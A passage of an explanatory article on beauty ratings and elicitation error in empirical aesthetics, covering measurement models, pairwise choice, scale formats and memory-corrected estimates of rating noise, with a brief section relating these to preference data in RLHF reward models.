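# Beauty ratings and the preferences behind them: measuring and correcting elicitation error

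## What a beauty rating records

A beauty rating is a number a person gives to report how beautiful they find something, usually on a fixed scale such as 1 to 7. Psychologists collect these ratings in empirical aesthetics, the experimental study of how people respond to pictures, faces, music and scenery. Rating is one form of elicitation, which is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference. Other forms include ranking a set of pictures and choosing between two. Researchers mostly use the answers to infer a latent preference, an evaluation that they assume the person holds but that nobody can observe directly. Elicitation error is the difference between the latent preference and what the answer implies about it.

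A hypothetical participant, Ruth, rates a photograph of a harbour at dusk on a seven-point scale. The question uses a typical wording from *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023), in which participants reported how much beauty they felt from looking at the image, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Ruth answers 5. This shows only that she picked 5 on one occasion, with that wording and after whatever pictures came before. The number alone doesn't show that she finds the photograph fairly beautiful, that she likes it better than a neighbour who gave it a 4, or that she would give it a 5 again next week, though most readers will take it to mean all three.

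### The measurement equation

A short equation separates the things that went into Ruth's answer:

R = g(u + c + e)

R is Ruth's rating, and u is her latent preference, which the equation treats as a position on a continuous line from ugly to beautiful (whether people have such a settled value is disputed). The context effect, c, is the consistent shift in her impression caused by the circumstances of asking, such as a flattering caption or a very ugly picture just before. Random error, e, covers moment-to-moment variation with no consistent direction, such as that caused by a lapse of attention. The response rule, g, is how she turns her impression into one of the seven permitted answers.

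Statisticians usually represent the response rule as a set of cut-points on the line. Seven answers need six cut-points, and Ruth gives the answer whose section of the line contains her impression, u + c + e. Her cut-points don't have to be evenly spaced. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, illustrate the effect with five invented response rules on a five-point scale. The same impression, at 2.5 on the underlying line, produces the answers 4, 3, 5, 5 and 4 under the five rules.

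The same thing happens with Ruth and three other people. Suppose Ruth's cut-points are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so she answers 5 for any impression between 0.5 and 1.5. Tom is a sterner marker, with each cut-point one unit higher than Ruth's. Ines has the same cut-points as Tom, and Karl has the same ones as Ruth. To keep the arithmetic simple, random error is zero for all four.

| Rater | Latent preference (u) | Context effect (c) | Impression | Impressions that earn a 5 | Answer |
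|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5 |
| Tom | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 4 |
| Ines | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 5 |
| Karl | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5 |

Ruth and Tom have the same taste for the harbour, but Ruth rates it 5 and Tom rates it 4. Ines and Karl also rate it 5, although their tastes differ from Ruth's and from each other's. Ines gives high marks sparingly, and Karl had just seen a run of dull pictures that made the harbour look better. A researcher who assumes that everyone marks like Ruth, and who takes each rating to mean the midpoint of the range it covers, would read a 5 as 1.0 and a 4 as 0. These estimates are nearly right for Ruth, but 1 unit too low for Ines, 0.7 too high for Karl and 1.2 too low for Tom.

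One rating is one equation with four unknowns, and collecting more ratings helps with only some of them. If Tom rates every picture about a point lower than Ruth does, he may like the pictures less or he may just use high numbers more sparingly, and his ratings fit both explanations equally well. Adding a unit to all his preferences and all his cut-points would leave every rating unchanged. But if context and random error are small, he likes the pictures he rates 6 more than those he rates 4, wherever his cut-points lie.

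### Random and systematic error

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. Random error is generally assumed to average zero over endless repetitions. Systematic error is the rest, a shift with a consistent cause and direction.

The table set random error to zero, but in practice it is never zero. Suppose Ruth's impression of the harbour varies around 1.2 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If someone could ask her many times, with no memory of earlier answers, she would say 5 about 65% of the time, 6 about 27% and 4 about 8%, with a very occasional 7. Pombo and colleagues treat any single answer as a random draw from a distribution of possible answers, and call the variance of that distribution the intrinsic variance of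 the rating. For Ruth it is about 0.33. Her actual answer, 5, was the most likely draw, but she could have given the same photograph a 6 without any difference in her taste.

Averaging reduces this kind of error at a known rate. The standard deviation of an average of n independent answers is the standard deviation of one answer divided by the square root of n, so four answers halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth. But averaging doesn't correct Karl's error. If the same dull pictures precede the harbour every time, each of his impressions is 0.6 too high, and so is the mean of four hundred of them. Averaging doesn't undo the response rule either. Ruth's average settles near 5.2, and the researcher still has to know her cut-points to recover her latent preference of 1.2.

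Whether a disturbance is random or systematic depends partly on the study's design. If the researcher reshuffles the pictures for each session, the preceding picture's influence on a rating varies between sessions and largely averages out. If the order is fixed, the same influence recurs in every session and stays in the mean. The study's purpose also matters, because Tom's strict ratings are a systematic error if we are comparing him with Ruth but harmless if we only want to know which of two pictures he prefers.

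### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement is free of random error. Psychometricians, who measure mental traits, express it as the variance of Ruth's long-run average answers across pictures divided by the total variance of her answers. A value of 1 means her answers contain no random error, and 0 means all the variation in them is random error. Researchers usually estimate reliability with test-retest reliability, the correlation between a person's answers to the same items on two occasions.

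Validity is the degree to which the answers measure what the researcher meant to measure. Reliable answers are not necessarily valid. Under the definition above, a stable bias counts towards reliability just as stable taste does, because Ruth's long-run average contains both her latent preference and every systematic error that recurs. Gobo (2021), in *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation*, gives the example of a broken thermometer, whose readings may be stable and reproducible without being true.

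Suppose Ruth hears "how beautiful is this photograph?" as a question about the photographer's skill. She judges skill consistently, and her two sets of ratings, made a month apart, correlate at 0.81, which is excellent by the standards of the field. But suppose her underlying judgements of skill, with the noise removed, correlate at only 0.5 with the beauty she feels. Her ratings then correlate with felt beauty at 0.5 × √0.81, or 0.45. Asking her ten more times and averaging her answers would raise that correlation towards 0.5 but not above it, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't change the fact that she is rating skill.

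Low reliability limits the validity of ratings, whatever they are taken to measure. If the random errors are unrelated to taste, the correlation between ratings and the latent preference cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. A reliability of 0.49 therefore limits the correlation to 0.7, even for a perfectly chosen question. Researchers check reliability first for this reason, although high reliability does not establish what the ratings measure.

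### Choosing between two pictures

Much of the trouble with Tom's ratings came from his cut-points. One way to avoid these is to show him two pictures and ask which is more beautiful, instead of asking for numbers. In the equation, he chooses A when his impression of A minus his impression of B is greater than zero, so zero is the only cut-point left.

The model for such choices is almost a century old. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same verdict. Each specimen, he supposed, sets off some process in the observer, and that process fluctuates. He named it the "discriminal process" so as to stay neutral on whether it was psychical, neural or chemical. Its most common value gives the specimen its place on the scale, and the spread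 around that value is its discriminal dispersion. On any one occasion the observer judges A better if A's momentary value is the higher. The further apart the two usual values are, relative to the spread, the more often the verdict goes the same way:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the observed share of choices for the first specimen. Thurstone's Case V, the simplest version, assumes equal dispersions and zero correlation, so the square root equals 1.41 times the shared dispersion. If Ruth chooses the harbour over a forest 84% of the time, x₁₂ is about 1, and the harbour's scale value is about 1.41 dispersions above the forest's.

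The correlation r accounts for shifts in judgment that the two specimens share. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood will see a little more excellence than usual in both. The mood directly raises the judge's ratings, but it mostly cancels out when the judge compares the two specimens.

Later researchers generally replaced the bell curve with the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape and simpler algebra. This gives the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B is

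P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If the two latent preferences are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of one unit gives 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. According to the same paper, fitted Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are usually very similar in practice. The logistic version also predicts that odds multiply, which is easy to check by hand. If Ruth picks the harbour over the forest at odds of 2 to 1, and the forest over a car park at 3 to 1, she should pick the harbour over the car park at 6 to 1.

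Choices leave out some things that a rating is meant to record. The formula uses only the difference between the two values, so adding ten units to every value changes no prediction, and Ruth's choices between the harbour and the forest can't show whether she finds either of them beautiful, however many she makes. The unit is also a convention. It depends on the size of the random error, so a 73% share can come from a small difference in taste with steady judgement or a large difference with erratic judgement. Thurstone acknowledged that "the psychological scale is at best an artificial construct."

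Context effects do not go away either. Suppose Ruth likes two pictures equally, but placing a picture on the left raises the log-odds that she chooses it by 0.4. She will choose the left picture 60% of the time, and a researcher who never swaps the sides will infer a preference of 0.4 that she doesn't have.

When the choices come from many people, the model can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a split in the group. If 73% of a crowd choose the harbour, each person may have a preference for it of one unit and choose it 73% of the time, or 73% of them may always choose it and the other 27% never. The model assigns the same number in both cases. Thurstone stated his law for one observer who judges the same pair repeatedly. He was less sure about extending it to a group whose members each judge the pair once, but he thought this was safe if the group "is not split in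 some curious way with prejudices".

### The same inference in AI training

Developers of AI systems rely on such choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a pleasing picture. They use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and use these to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would judge a new output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly on the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a larger set of training methods, some of which use tasks with checkable answers instead of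 human opinion. Companies that run image generators similarly show a user several images, record which one the user selects and train on that selection. The user's task is close to Ruth's choice between the harbour and the forest.

The standard reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula with a neural network supplying the values. The network gives each output a single score, and the difference between two scores predicts the chance that a person prefers one to the other. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the chance the network gave it. If the network scores the chosen output one unit above the rejected one, it gave that choice a 73% chance and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the chosen output one unit below, the penalty is 1.31. Training lowers the average penalty across all the recorded choices. Some developers ask people how strongly they prefer an output,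 on a scale of up to eight points, but, as Lambert notes, still reduce the reply to a win or loss.

So the score takes the place of u, but the developers fit it to choices that also contain c and e. A large collection of comparisons removes much of the random error, but not the error introduced when labellers in a hurry pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. If enough labellers do this, the reward model will score longer answers higher, as though people valued length, and the final step will train the language model to write long answers.

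In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that the method assumes each person has a preference about the output, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. In their example of a failure, one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A labeller who always reads it as "informative" will give consistent answers and pass a test-retest check, just as Ruth did when she rated the photographer's skill. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that to detect the difference, developers have to examine how labellers interpret the criterion, for example by comparing response patterns across groups or asking labellers what they took the word to mean.

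## Choosing the question and the response scale

A researcher who wants to know what Ruth thinks of the harbour photograph can ask her several questions. "How beautiful is it?" is about the photograph, and Ruth may answer with what she takes to be the general opinion. "How much beauty do you feel?" is about her own experience. "Do you like it?" doesn't mention beauty, and she might like a picture because it is funny or reminds her of a holiday. "Would you want it?" brings in practical matters, such as whether she has wall space. Each question measures a different latent preference, so changing the question changes u in the measurement equation.

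### Beauty and liking

The wording of the question matters more for some pictures than for others. In *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings*, Sidhu, McDougall and colleagues (2018) asked one group of students to rate paintings from ugly to beautiful on a nine-point scale and another group to rate the same paintings from dislike to like, with at least 40 students in each group. The average beauty and liking ratings correlated at 0.93 across 240 representational paintings, mostly landscapes, but at 0.27 across 240 abstract paintings. Average liking was higher than average beauty for the abstract paintings (4.62 against 4.14) and slightly lower for the representational ones (4.85 against 4.99).

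Some of the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 may be noise. Different people answered the two questions, and if students agree less about abstract art, an average over forty of them is less stable, which lowers any correlation. The liking averages can't have been mostly noise, because they correlated at 0.62 with another group's ratings of how emotional the abstract paintings were. But the beauty averages for those paintings didn't correlate above 0.35 with any other quality the students rated. A researcher can probably use liking as a stand-in for beauty with landscapes, but it would be unreliable with abstract art.

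Some researchers ask participants to rate "aesthetic quality" instead of beauty, hoping for a more objective judgement of artistic value. Sidhu and colleagues doubt that participants can give one. They suspect that people rate beauty by how much they like the work themselves and quality by how much they expect others to like it.

### Attractiveness and sexual attraction

Studies of faces usually ask how attractive a face is. The answers are probably not a good measure of sexual attraction, or of whom the rater would want as a partner, although many researchers have read them that way. Eugen Wassiliwizky, a cognitive neuropsychologist in Frankfurt, and three colleagues pooled 1.5 million ratings by more than 28,500 people in a meta-analysis. On average, both sexes rated women's faces as more attractive than men's (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Women's Faces Are Rated More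 Attractive than Men's Worldwide*, 2026), and the gap was especially large when heterosexual women did the rating (same institute, *The Perception of Male Beauty*, 2026). If the ratings measured sexual attraction, heterosexual women should have favoured the men. Wassiliwizky concludes that the ratings may reflect a broader aesthetic judgement, and suggests that researchers studying sexual attraction use more direct measures.

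The result doesn't show that the ratings measure only beauty either. *Both men and women rate female faces as more attractive* (Petrova, 2026) reports the team's suggestion that women may rate other women generously, out of solidarity or because many societies teach them to value appearance. In the measurement equation, such generosity would be a systematic error, not a difference in felt beauty. After allowing for how average and how youthful the faces looked, the team found that differences between typically male and typically female face shapes explained about a third of the gap among female raters and nearly half among male raters. The rest could be generosity or something else in the faces that the shape measurements missed. The gap disappeared when people rated themselves.

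Other evidence is consistent with Wassiliwizky's argument. In *Sex-Specificity in the Reward Value of Facial Attractiveness*, Hahn, DeBruine and Jones (2015) collected ratings of 50 men's faces from heterosexual and homosexual men and women. The average ratings from any two of these four groups correlated above 0.70, so people with no sexual interest in men ranked the faces much as the others did. Adults will also rate babies for attractiveness. In *The Motivational Salience of Infant Faces Is Similar for Men and Women*, a panel's attractiveness and cuteness ratings of infant faces correlated at 0.83.

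### Wanting to keep looking

Researchers who study wanting often measure it by effort. In the usual task, viewers see a face for a few seconds and can press keys to keep it on the screen longer or remove it sooner. Itzhak Aharon and colleagues (2001), in *Beautiful Faces Have Variable Reward Value*, gave this task to young heterosexual men. The men rated both beautiful women and beautiful men as attractive, but they worked only to keep looking at the women. Levy, Ariely and colleagues (2008), in *Gender differences in the motivational processing of facial beauty*, gave both the rating task and the key-press task to men and women. Heterosexual men again worked harder for women's faces than for men's, but heterosexual women didn't work harder for men's faces than for women's.

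Hahn and colleagues ran a larger version with 520 people, 130 in each combination of sex and sexual orientation. Each face stayed on screen for four seconds by default, and each key press added or removed a tenth of a second. Half the participants saw faces of the sex they were attracted to, and the rest saw faces of the sex they were not attracted to. Participants pressed keys 628 times on average. Both groups worked harder for attractive faces, though attractiveness made a bigger difference for the preferred sex. The extra effort for attractive faces of the non-preferred sex weakens the clean split in the 2001 study. The results also differ from those of the 2008 study, since heterosexual women favoured the preferred sex about as much as everyone else did.

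Key presses depend partly on boredom and on whether pressing less lets the viewer finish the experiment sooner, so they shouldn't be treated as more truthful than ratings. Hahn and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to finish early by telling participants that the task would last three and a half minutes whatever they did. A person can find a face beautiful and still have seen enough of it after four seconds. These responses are consistent, so a researcher shouldn't correct them.

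### How many points a scale needs

A response scale with few options discards information because different impressions get the same number. Suppose Ruth's impressions of many pictures follow a bell curve and she uses every answer equally often. Her answers then correlate with her impressions at 0.80 with two options, 0.89 with three and 0.96 with seven. Going from seven options to 101 raises the correlation only to 0.98.

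People don't always use every option, and a long scale may require finer distinctions than they can make, so the arithmetic needs checking against real answers. *The psychometrics of rating facial attractiveness using different response scales* (Kramer, Ritchie and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 535 people to nine formats: a choice between "unattractive" and "attractive", six numbered scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–10, a slider showing a number from 0 to 100, and a slider with no number. Everyone judged the same 40 faces twice in one sitting.

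| Format | Correlation between a person's two sets of answers | Average correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 1–5 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 1–7 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 1–8 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 1–9 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 1–10 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 0–100 slider | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Slider without numbers | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The differences in self-consistency are small, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The three-point scale did worst on both measures, which is consistent with a coarse scale losing information. People who had only two options repeated 89% of their answers, but this isn't comparable with the other results in the table, even though it looks better. Someone who called a random 30% of the faces attractive each time would still match 58% of their own earlier answers.

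Kramer and colleagues also checked whether people divide the scale evenly by comparing each scale with the unnumbered slider. On the 1–5, 1–7, 1–8 and 0–100 scales, one step corresponded to about an equal share of the slider. On the two-option, 1–3, 1–9 and 1–10 scales, a step covered more than its equal share. Average scores also differed more from person to person on the 1–9 and 1–10 scales. Both findings slightly favour the middle lengths, but Kramer and colleagues mainly conclude that the choice of scale matters very little. That is probably right for faces, and the traditional seven points are a reasonable default. They also cite simulations in which two or three points are enough if the researcher only wants an average over many people, while five to seven are needed to study individuals.

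### Ratings compared with choices

Kramer's formats all ask for a judgement of one face at a time. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, compared such judgements with choices between two items. They had 145 people rate 20 abstract paintings from −10 ("totally dislike") to +10 ("totally like"), then choose the better-liked painting in all 190 possible pairs, then rate the paintings again. The choices were fairly consistent. The average participant produced 39 loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whereas someone choosing at random would produce about 285.

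Kattner and Gast used the Bradley-Terry model in an older notation. Each painting has a positive weight, w, and the chance of choosing A over B is w_A / (w_A + w_B). They fitted the weights to the choices of the whole group and found that the average ratings followed the logarithm of the weights:

rating = a · log(w / b)

Here a and b are constants estimated from the data. This curve accounted for 89% of the variance between paintings in the first ratings and 97% in the second. People gave the second ratings just after making 190 choices among the same paintings, so the closer fit is less impressive than it looks.

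The most popular painting had a weight, w, 16.6 times that of the least popular, and its first rating was about 6.5 points higher (3.4 against −3.1). A factor of 16.6 is just over four doublings, so each doubling of the weight went with about 1.6 rating points. Kattner and Gast take the weights as the real scale of liking, and conclude that people like the top painting more than 16 times as much as the bottom one and that ratings can't be taken at face value. But the logarithm of w is u, the latent preference in the form of the model that the previous section used. Ratings rise in a straight line with u, so equal steps on the rating scale go with equal steps in preference. The model fits the choices equally well on either scale. The figure of 16.6 is the model's odds that a person will choose the top painting over the bottom one, and we can infer little from it about how strongly any one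 person felt. Those odds predict that 94% of people will choose the top painting, and 137 of the 144 people whose choices Kattner and Gast analysed (95%) did so.

The same experiment with 20 faces gave a similar curve, but only after Kattner and Gast changed the model. A model with one weight per face didn't fit the combined choices of men and women, so they added a term for whether the face was male or female. The simpler model did fit when they analysed male and female participants separately, which suggests that the misfit came partly from pooling two groups with somewhat different tastes.

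Mühlbauer and Rolke's *How to Measure Beauty* compared ratings with pairwise choices for pictures of chairs and repeated each measurement ten times. The repetition reduced random error, so a real disagreement between the two methods would have been easier to see. The two methods gave very similar beauty judgements, and people's answers correlated strongly from one repetition to the next.

If both methods give nearly the same order, the reasons to prefer choices are precision and speed. In *Why rate when you could compare*, Clark, Howard and colleagues had people judge the strength of 82 men from photographs of their bodies. They scored the choices with the Elo system from chess, in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and more points if the win was unexpected. Elo scores don't require every pair, which matters because 82 pictures make 3,321 pairs. The scores correlated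 above 0.95 with the average ratings. People also made choices about two-thirds faster than ratings, and half as many participants produced very comparable scores. Strength has a physical basis that beauty lacks, so choices may not save as much time or as many participants when people judge beauty.

Other studies give mixed results on whether comparisons work better than ratings. *Measuring Aesthetic Preferences of Neural Style Transfer* found that 8,250 comparisons of 75 computer-generated images identified patterns of preference more precisely than rating scales did. *Rating or comparing*, in which people judged how expected the events in short videos were, found similar reliability for the two methods and only a modest gain from comparing.

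### Choosing the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, a person sees four or five items at once and picks the best and the worst. With five pictures, these two picks determine seven of the ten pairwise comparisons, since the best beats the other four and the worst loses to the remaining three. The simplest score for a picture is the number of times the person picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst.

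Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, compared best-worst scaling with nine-point ratings. For the attractiveness of 30 faces, the group scores from the two methods correlated at 0.99. Participants then ranked some of the faces in sets of three, and their own best-worst scores predicted these rankings better than their own ratings did. Ranking resembles best-worst choice more than it resembles rating, so this test slightly favoured best-worst scaling. To avoid this bias, Burton and colleagues next had people repeat the same task some days later. For distinctiveness, the average correlation between the two sessions was 0.66 for best-worst scores and 0.53 for ratings. For trustworthiness, judged on a different set of faces, the averages were 0.76 and 0.63.

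These are sizeable gains, but the best-worst method also collected more information about each face. In the distinctiveness study, each face appeared on five best-worst screens, while people in the rating condition rated it once. Averaging two ratings of each face would halve the random error variance and should raise the correlation from 0.53 to about 0.69, provided the errors are independent. For trustworthiness, the same calculation gives 0.77. A researcher with time for a second round of ratings may therefore get most of the benefit without changing the method. Rating is still harder than making best-worst choices for people who struggle to remember how they have been using the numbers, such as young children.

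### Preference reversals

Ratings and choices can give similar average scores and still disagree about a particular pair. In a preference reversal, a person puts one option higher when judging the two separately, then chooses the other. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) reported the classic case in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their pairs compared a 99% chance of winning $4 (and 1% of losing $1) with a 33% chance of winning $16 (and 67% of losing $2), bets worth on average $3.95 and $3.94.

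In their first experiment, 173 students chose between bets of these two kinds and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Random error alone should produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite kind was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people naming a price start from the sum they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning.

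Beauty ratings differ from prices, but people give both as numbers, and judging pictures also involves weighing one quality against another. Ruth might give a bright, simple poster a 6 and a dim, intricate etching a 5 when she sees them on separate screens. If she saw them side by side, she might notice the etching's detail more and choose it. The context effect, c, would then depend on the response format, and the format alone would not show that either answer reflected her taste.

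Such reversals are compatible with the 0.99 correlation in the study of attractive faces. That correlation mostly reflects large differences between faces, and averaging over hundreds of people can hide reversals that go in different directions. To find them, a researcher has to give the same person both tasks more than once. If Ruth rates the poster higher but chooses the etching in nearly every session, the disagreement is systematic. If her answers vary in both tasks, she may just find the two pictures about equally beautiful.

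### Matching the format to the purpose

The decision between ratings and pairwise choices depends largely on whether the researcher needs to know how beautiful someone finds a picture or only which pictures they prefer. Pairwise choices give only the order. Ratings also record the level, but they depend on how strictly each person rates, so differences between people's averages may reflect both taste and scale use. A researcher comparing two versions of one photograph doesn't need the level, so pairwise choice is the cleaner method.

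Ratings also require few responses. For thirty pictures, each person gives 30 ratings, compared with 435 choices if they see every pair, or about 30 best-worst screens. Sliders take no more effort than numbered scales and were slightly more consistent, but the gain is too small to justify switching in the middle of a series of studies. Best-worst choice is most useful when the researcher wants an accurate order for each individual and can show several pictures at once.

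Burton and colleagues suggest recovering the absolute level by adding an "anchor" question to the choices. For trustworthiness, the question could be whether the participant would lend the person money. For photographs, Ruth could say which ones she finds beautiful at all, which places a fixed point on the order her choices produced. But her answer depends on her cut-point for "beautiful", so the anchor brings back a small part of the problem that the choices removed. Asking whether she would hang the photograph at home is more concrete, but it measures whether she wants the photograph rather than whether she finds it beautiful.

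## Repeating the question to estimate the noise in one person's ratings

To estimate how much random error affects Ruth's rating of 5 for the harbour photograph, a researcher has to ask her the same question about the same picture again. A single rating doesn't show the size of its own error. Her ratings of other pictures don't help, because her 2 for a car park and her 6 for a poster differ mostly because of her taste. Other people's ratings of the harbour also reflect differences in taste and strictness, so they don't isolate the noise either.

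Suppose she rates five pictures in the morning and again in the afternoon, and her answers change by +1, 0, −1, 0 and +1. Her latent preference cancels out of each difference, and so does anything else that stayed the same, such as her strictness. The random errors of the two answers remain. If they are independent and equally large, the variance of a difference is twice the variance of one answer, so

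variance of one answer = sum of squared differences / (2 × number of pictures)

For Ruth this is 3/10, or 0.3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55. An estimate from five pictures is rough, with a standard error of about a third of its value. Thirty pictures would reduce that to about 13%. Any systematic error that recurs cancels in the same way, so the estimate leaves it out.

The calculation fails if Ruth remembers her first answers. People like to be consistent, so if she recalls giving the harbour a 5, she may give it a 5 again, and the difference will be zero however uncertain she was. Pombo and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and others, who asked people the same question twice in one questionnaire. Schwarz's team compared people who claimed to remember their first answer with people who were only guessing at it, and estimated that 17% had reproduced it from memory. This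 estimate doesn't show how much memory reduces the apparent noise in a set of ratings.

### Rating a picture from memory

In their first experiment, Pombo and colleagues measured this by having people rate pictures they couldn't see. Fifty participants rated 75 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes, each with an arbitrary one-syllable name such as Rose or Fred. They answered on a slider from 1 to 7 with no tick marks and never learned the exact number it recorded, which made their answers harder to memorise.

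Three more rounds followed. In the repeat round, participants rated the same photographs again. In the memory round, they saw only the names and had to recall the photograph that went with each one and rate how much beauty they felt from it. Some did the repeat round first, and others did the memory round first. In the last round, they picked which of three photographs belonged to each name. They got 59.5% right, where guessing would give 33.3%, so they knew about 39% of the names.

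The analysis used only the names that people had matched correctly. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.91 between first and repeat ratings, and 2.37 between first and memory ratings. About a third of the correct matches were probably lucky guesses, which inflate the second figure. Pombo and colleagues corrected for these guesses using the standard deviation for pictures that people had matched wrongly, which was 2.64, and estimated a standard deviation of 2.23 for pictures that people really remembered.

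They then modelled a repeat rating as a mixture of two sources, the memory of the first occasion and a fresh look at the picture. Perception researchers use the same model for a listener who combines the sound of a voice with the movement of the speaker's lips. Each source has a precision, which is one divided by its variance. A person who combines the sources in the best possible way gives more weight to the more precise one, and the precision of the result is the sum of the two. To find the variability of the fresh look alone, we subtract the precision of memory from the precision of the repeat ratings:

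1/σ_I² = 1/σ_R² − 1/σ_M²

Here σ_R, σ_M and σ_I are the standard deviations for the repeat round (0.91), memory (2.23) and immediate perception (the fresh look). The precision of the repeat ratings is 1/0.91², or 1.208, and that of memory is 1/2.23², or 0.201. The difference, 1.007, is the precision of immediate perception, so σ_I is 1.00. Memory therefore has a weight of 0.201/1.208, or about 17%, in a repeat rating. If Ruth gave a picture a 5 the first time and remembers that accurately, but a fresh look alone would now lead her to a 4, she would answer about 4.2.

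All of these standard deviations describe differences between two ratings. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation for a single rating is smaller by a factor of the square root of 2. The corrected figure for one rating is therefore 1.00/1.41, or 0.71 of a point, and its variance is 0.5. If the errors are also normally distributed, about 95% of a person's ratings of one picture would fall within 1.4 points of their long-run average, which is a wide range on a 1-to-7 scale.

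### How far to trust the correction

Pombo and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that the precisions of memory and perception add together. The second is that the memory ratings reflect how well people remember the picture and its rating, not the name. The second assumption is weaker. Even for correctly matched names, the first ratings predicted only 2% of the variance in the memory ratings, compared with 81% in the repeat round. A photograph is probably a much better reminder of an old rating than a name learned a few minutes earlier. If seeing the photographs brought back the old ratings with a standard deviation of 1.37 instead of 2.23, σ_I would be 1.22.

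The correction may also be too large. The formula gives a similar result for pictures that people had apparently forgotten, still raising 0.91 to 0.97 when used with 2.64, the figure for wrongly matched names. A participant with no memory of a picture can give a middling rating and be roughly right by luck, which the formula counts as memory. So 1.00 is a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could be slightly lower or much higher.

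The second experiment repeated the procedure with a judgement that has a correct answer. Participants saw 75 coloured ellipses and rated how far each had been squashed from a perfect circle. The standard deviation was 0.97 before the correction for memory and about 1.07 after it, so the 42 people in the analysis were no more consistent in judging shape than the first group had been in judging beauty. The noise in beauty ratings may therefore have more to do with using a slider than with changeable taste. The memory correction is less reliable in this experiment, because participants knew under 9% of the names and Pombo and colleagues had to infer the memory figure from a small difference between correctly matched ellipses (2.34) and wrongly matched ones (2.37).

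### Sets of one, nine and seventy-five pictures

Recall should affect repeated ratings more when people have fewer pictures to keep apart. In their seventh experiment, Pombo and colleagues had two groups of 25 people do the same four rounds, one group with sets of nine pictures and the other with a single picture at a time. Everyone rated 75 pictures in total, so the one-picture group went through the four rounds 75 times.

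| Pictures in the set | Repeat round (σ_R) | Memory round (σ_M) | Corrected (σ_I) | Corrected, for a single rating | Share of the corrected variance visible in the repeat round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 21% |
| 9 | 0.64 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 77% |
| 75 | 0.91 | 2.23 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 83% |

With only one picture, repeating the question is nearly useless for measuring noise, because people mostly put the slider back where they had just left it. It is a much better measure with nine pictures, and better still with 75.

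In their abstract, Pombo and colleagues describe these results as changes in variance, with memory contributing half the measured variance for a single picture and adding only 10% for nine or more, but the figures in the results section are standard deviations. For 75 pictures, the correction raises the standard deviation by 10% and the variance by about 20%. For nine pictures, the increases are 14% and about 30%. For one picture, the standard deviation roughly doubles and the variance more than quadruples. Reliability is a ratio of variances, so a researcher who used the abstract's 10% to adjust a reliability would make only about half the necessary correction.

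The same slip affects a third result. The corrected standard deviation grows as the 0.15 power of the number of pictures, so the variance grows as the 0.30 power. Doubling the number of pictures raises the standard deviation by about 11% and the variance by about 23%.

Pombo and colleagues suggest that ratings really become noisier in larger sets, perhaps because people spread their attention more thinly. But a larger set also puts more time between the two ratings, and they acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects. They propose giving people a distracting task between ratings, so that the delay stays the same while the number of pictures changes. The correction may also fail to remove all of the effect of memory in small sets. For one picture, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. The rounded figures in the table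 give 0.47 instead of the published 0.52, and given the confidence interval for the ratio of the two variances, the result could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.63.

Besides memory, the preceding picture might shift a rating. Pombo and colleagues tested for this in their other four experiments and found no effect when the pictures were varied.

### Leaving weeks or months between ratings

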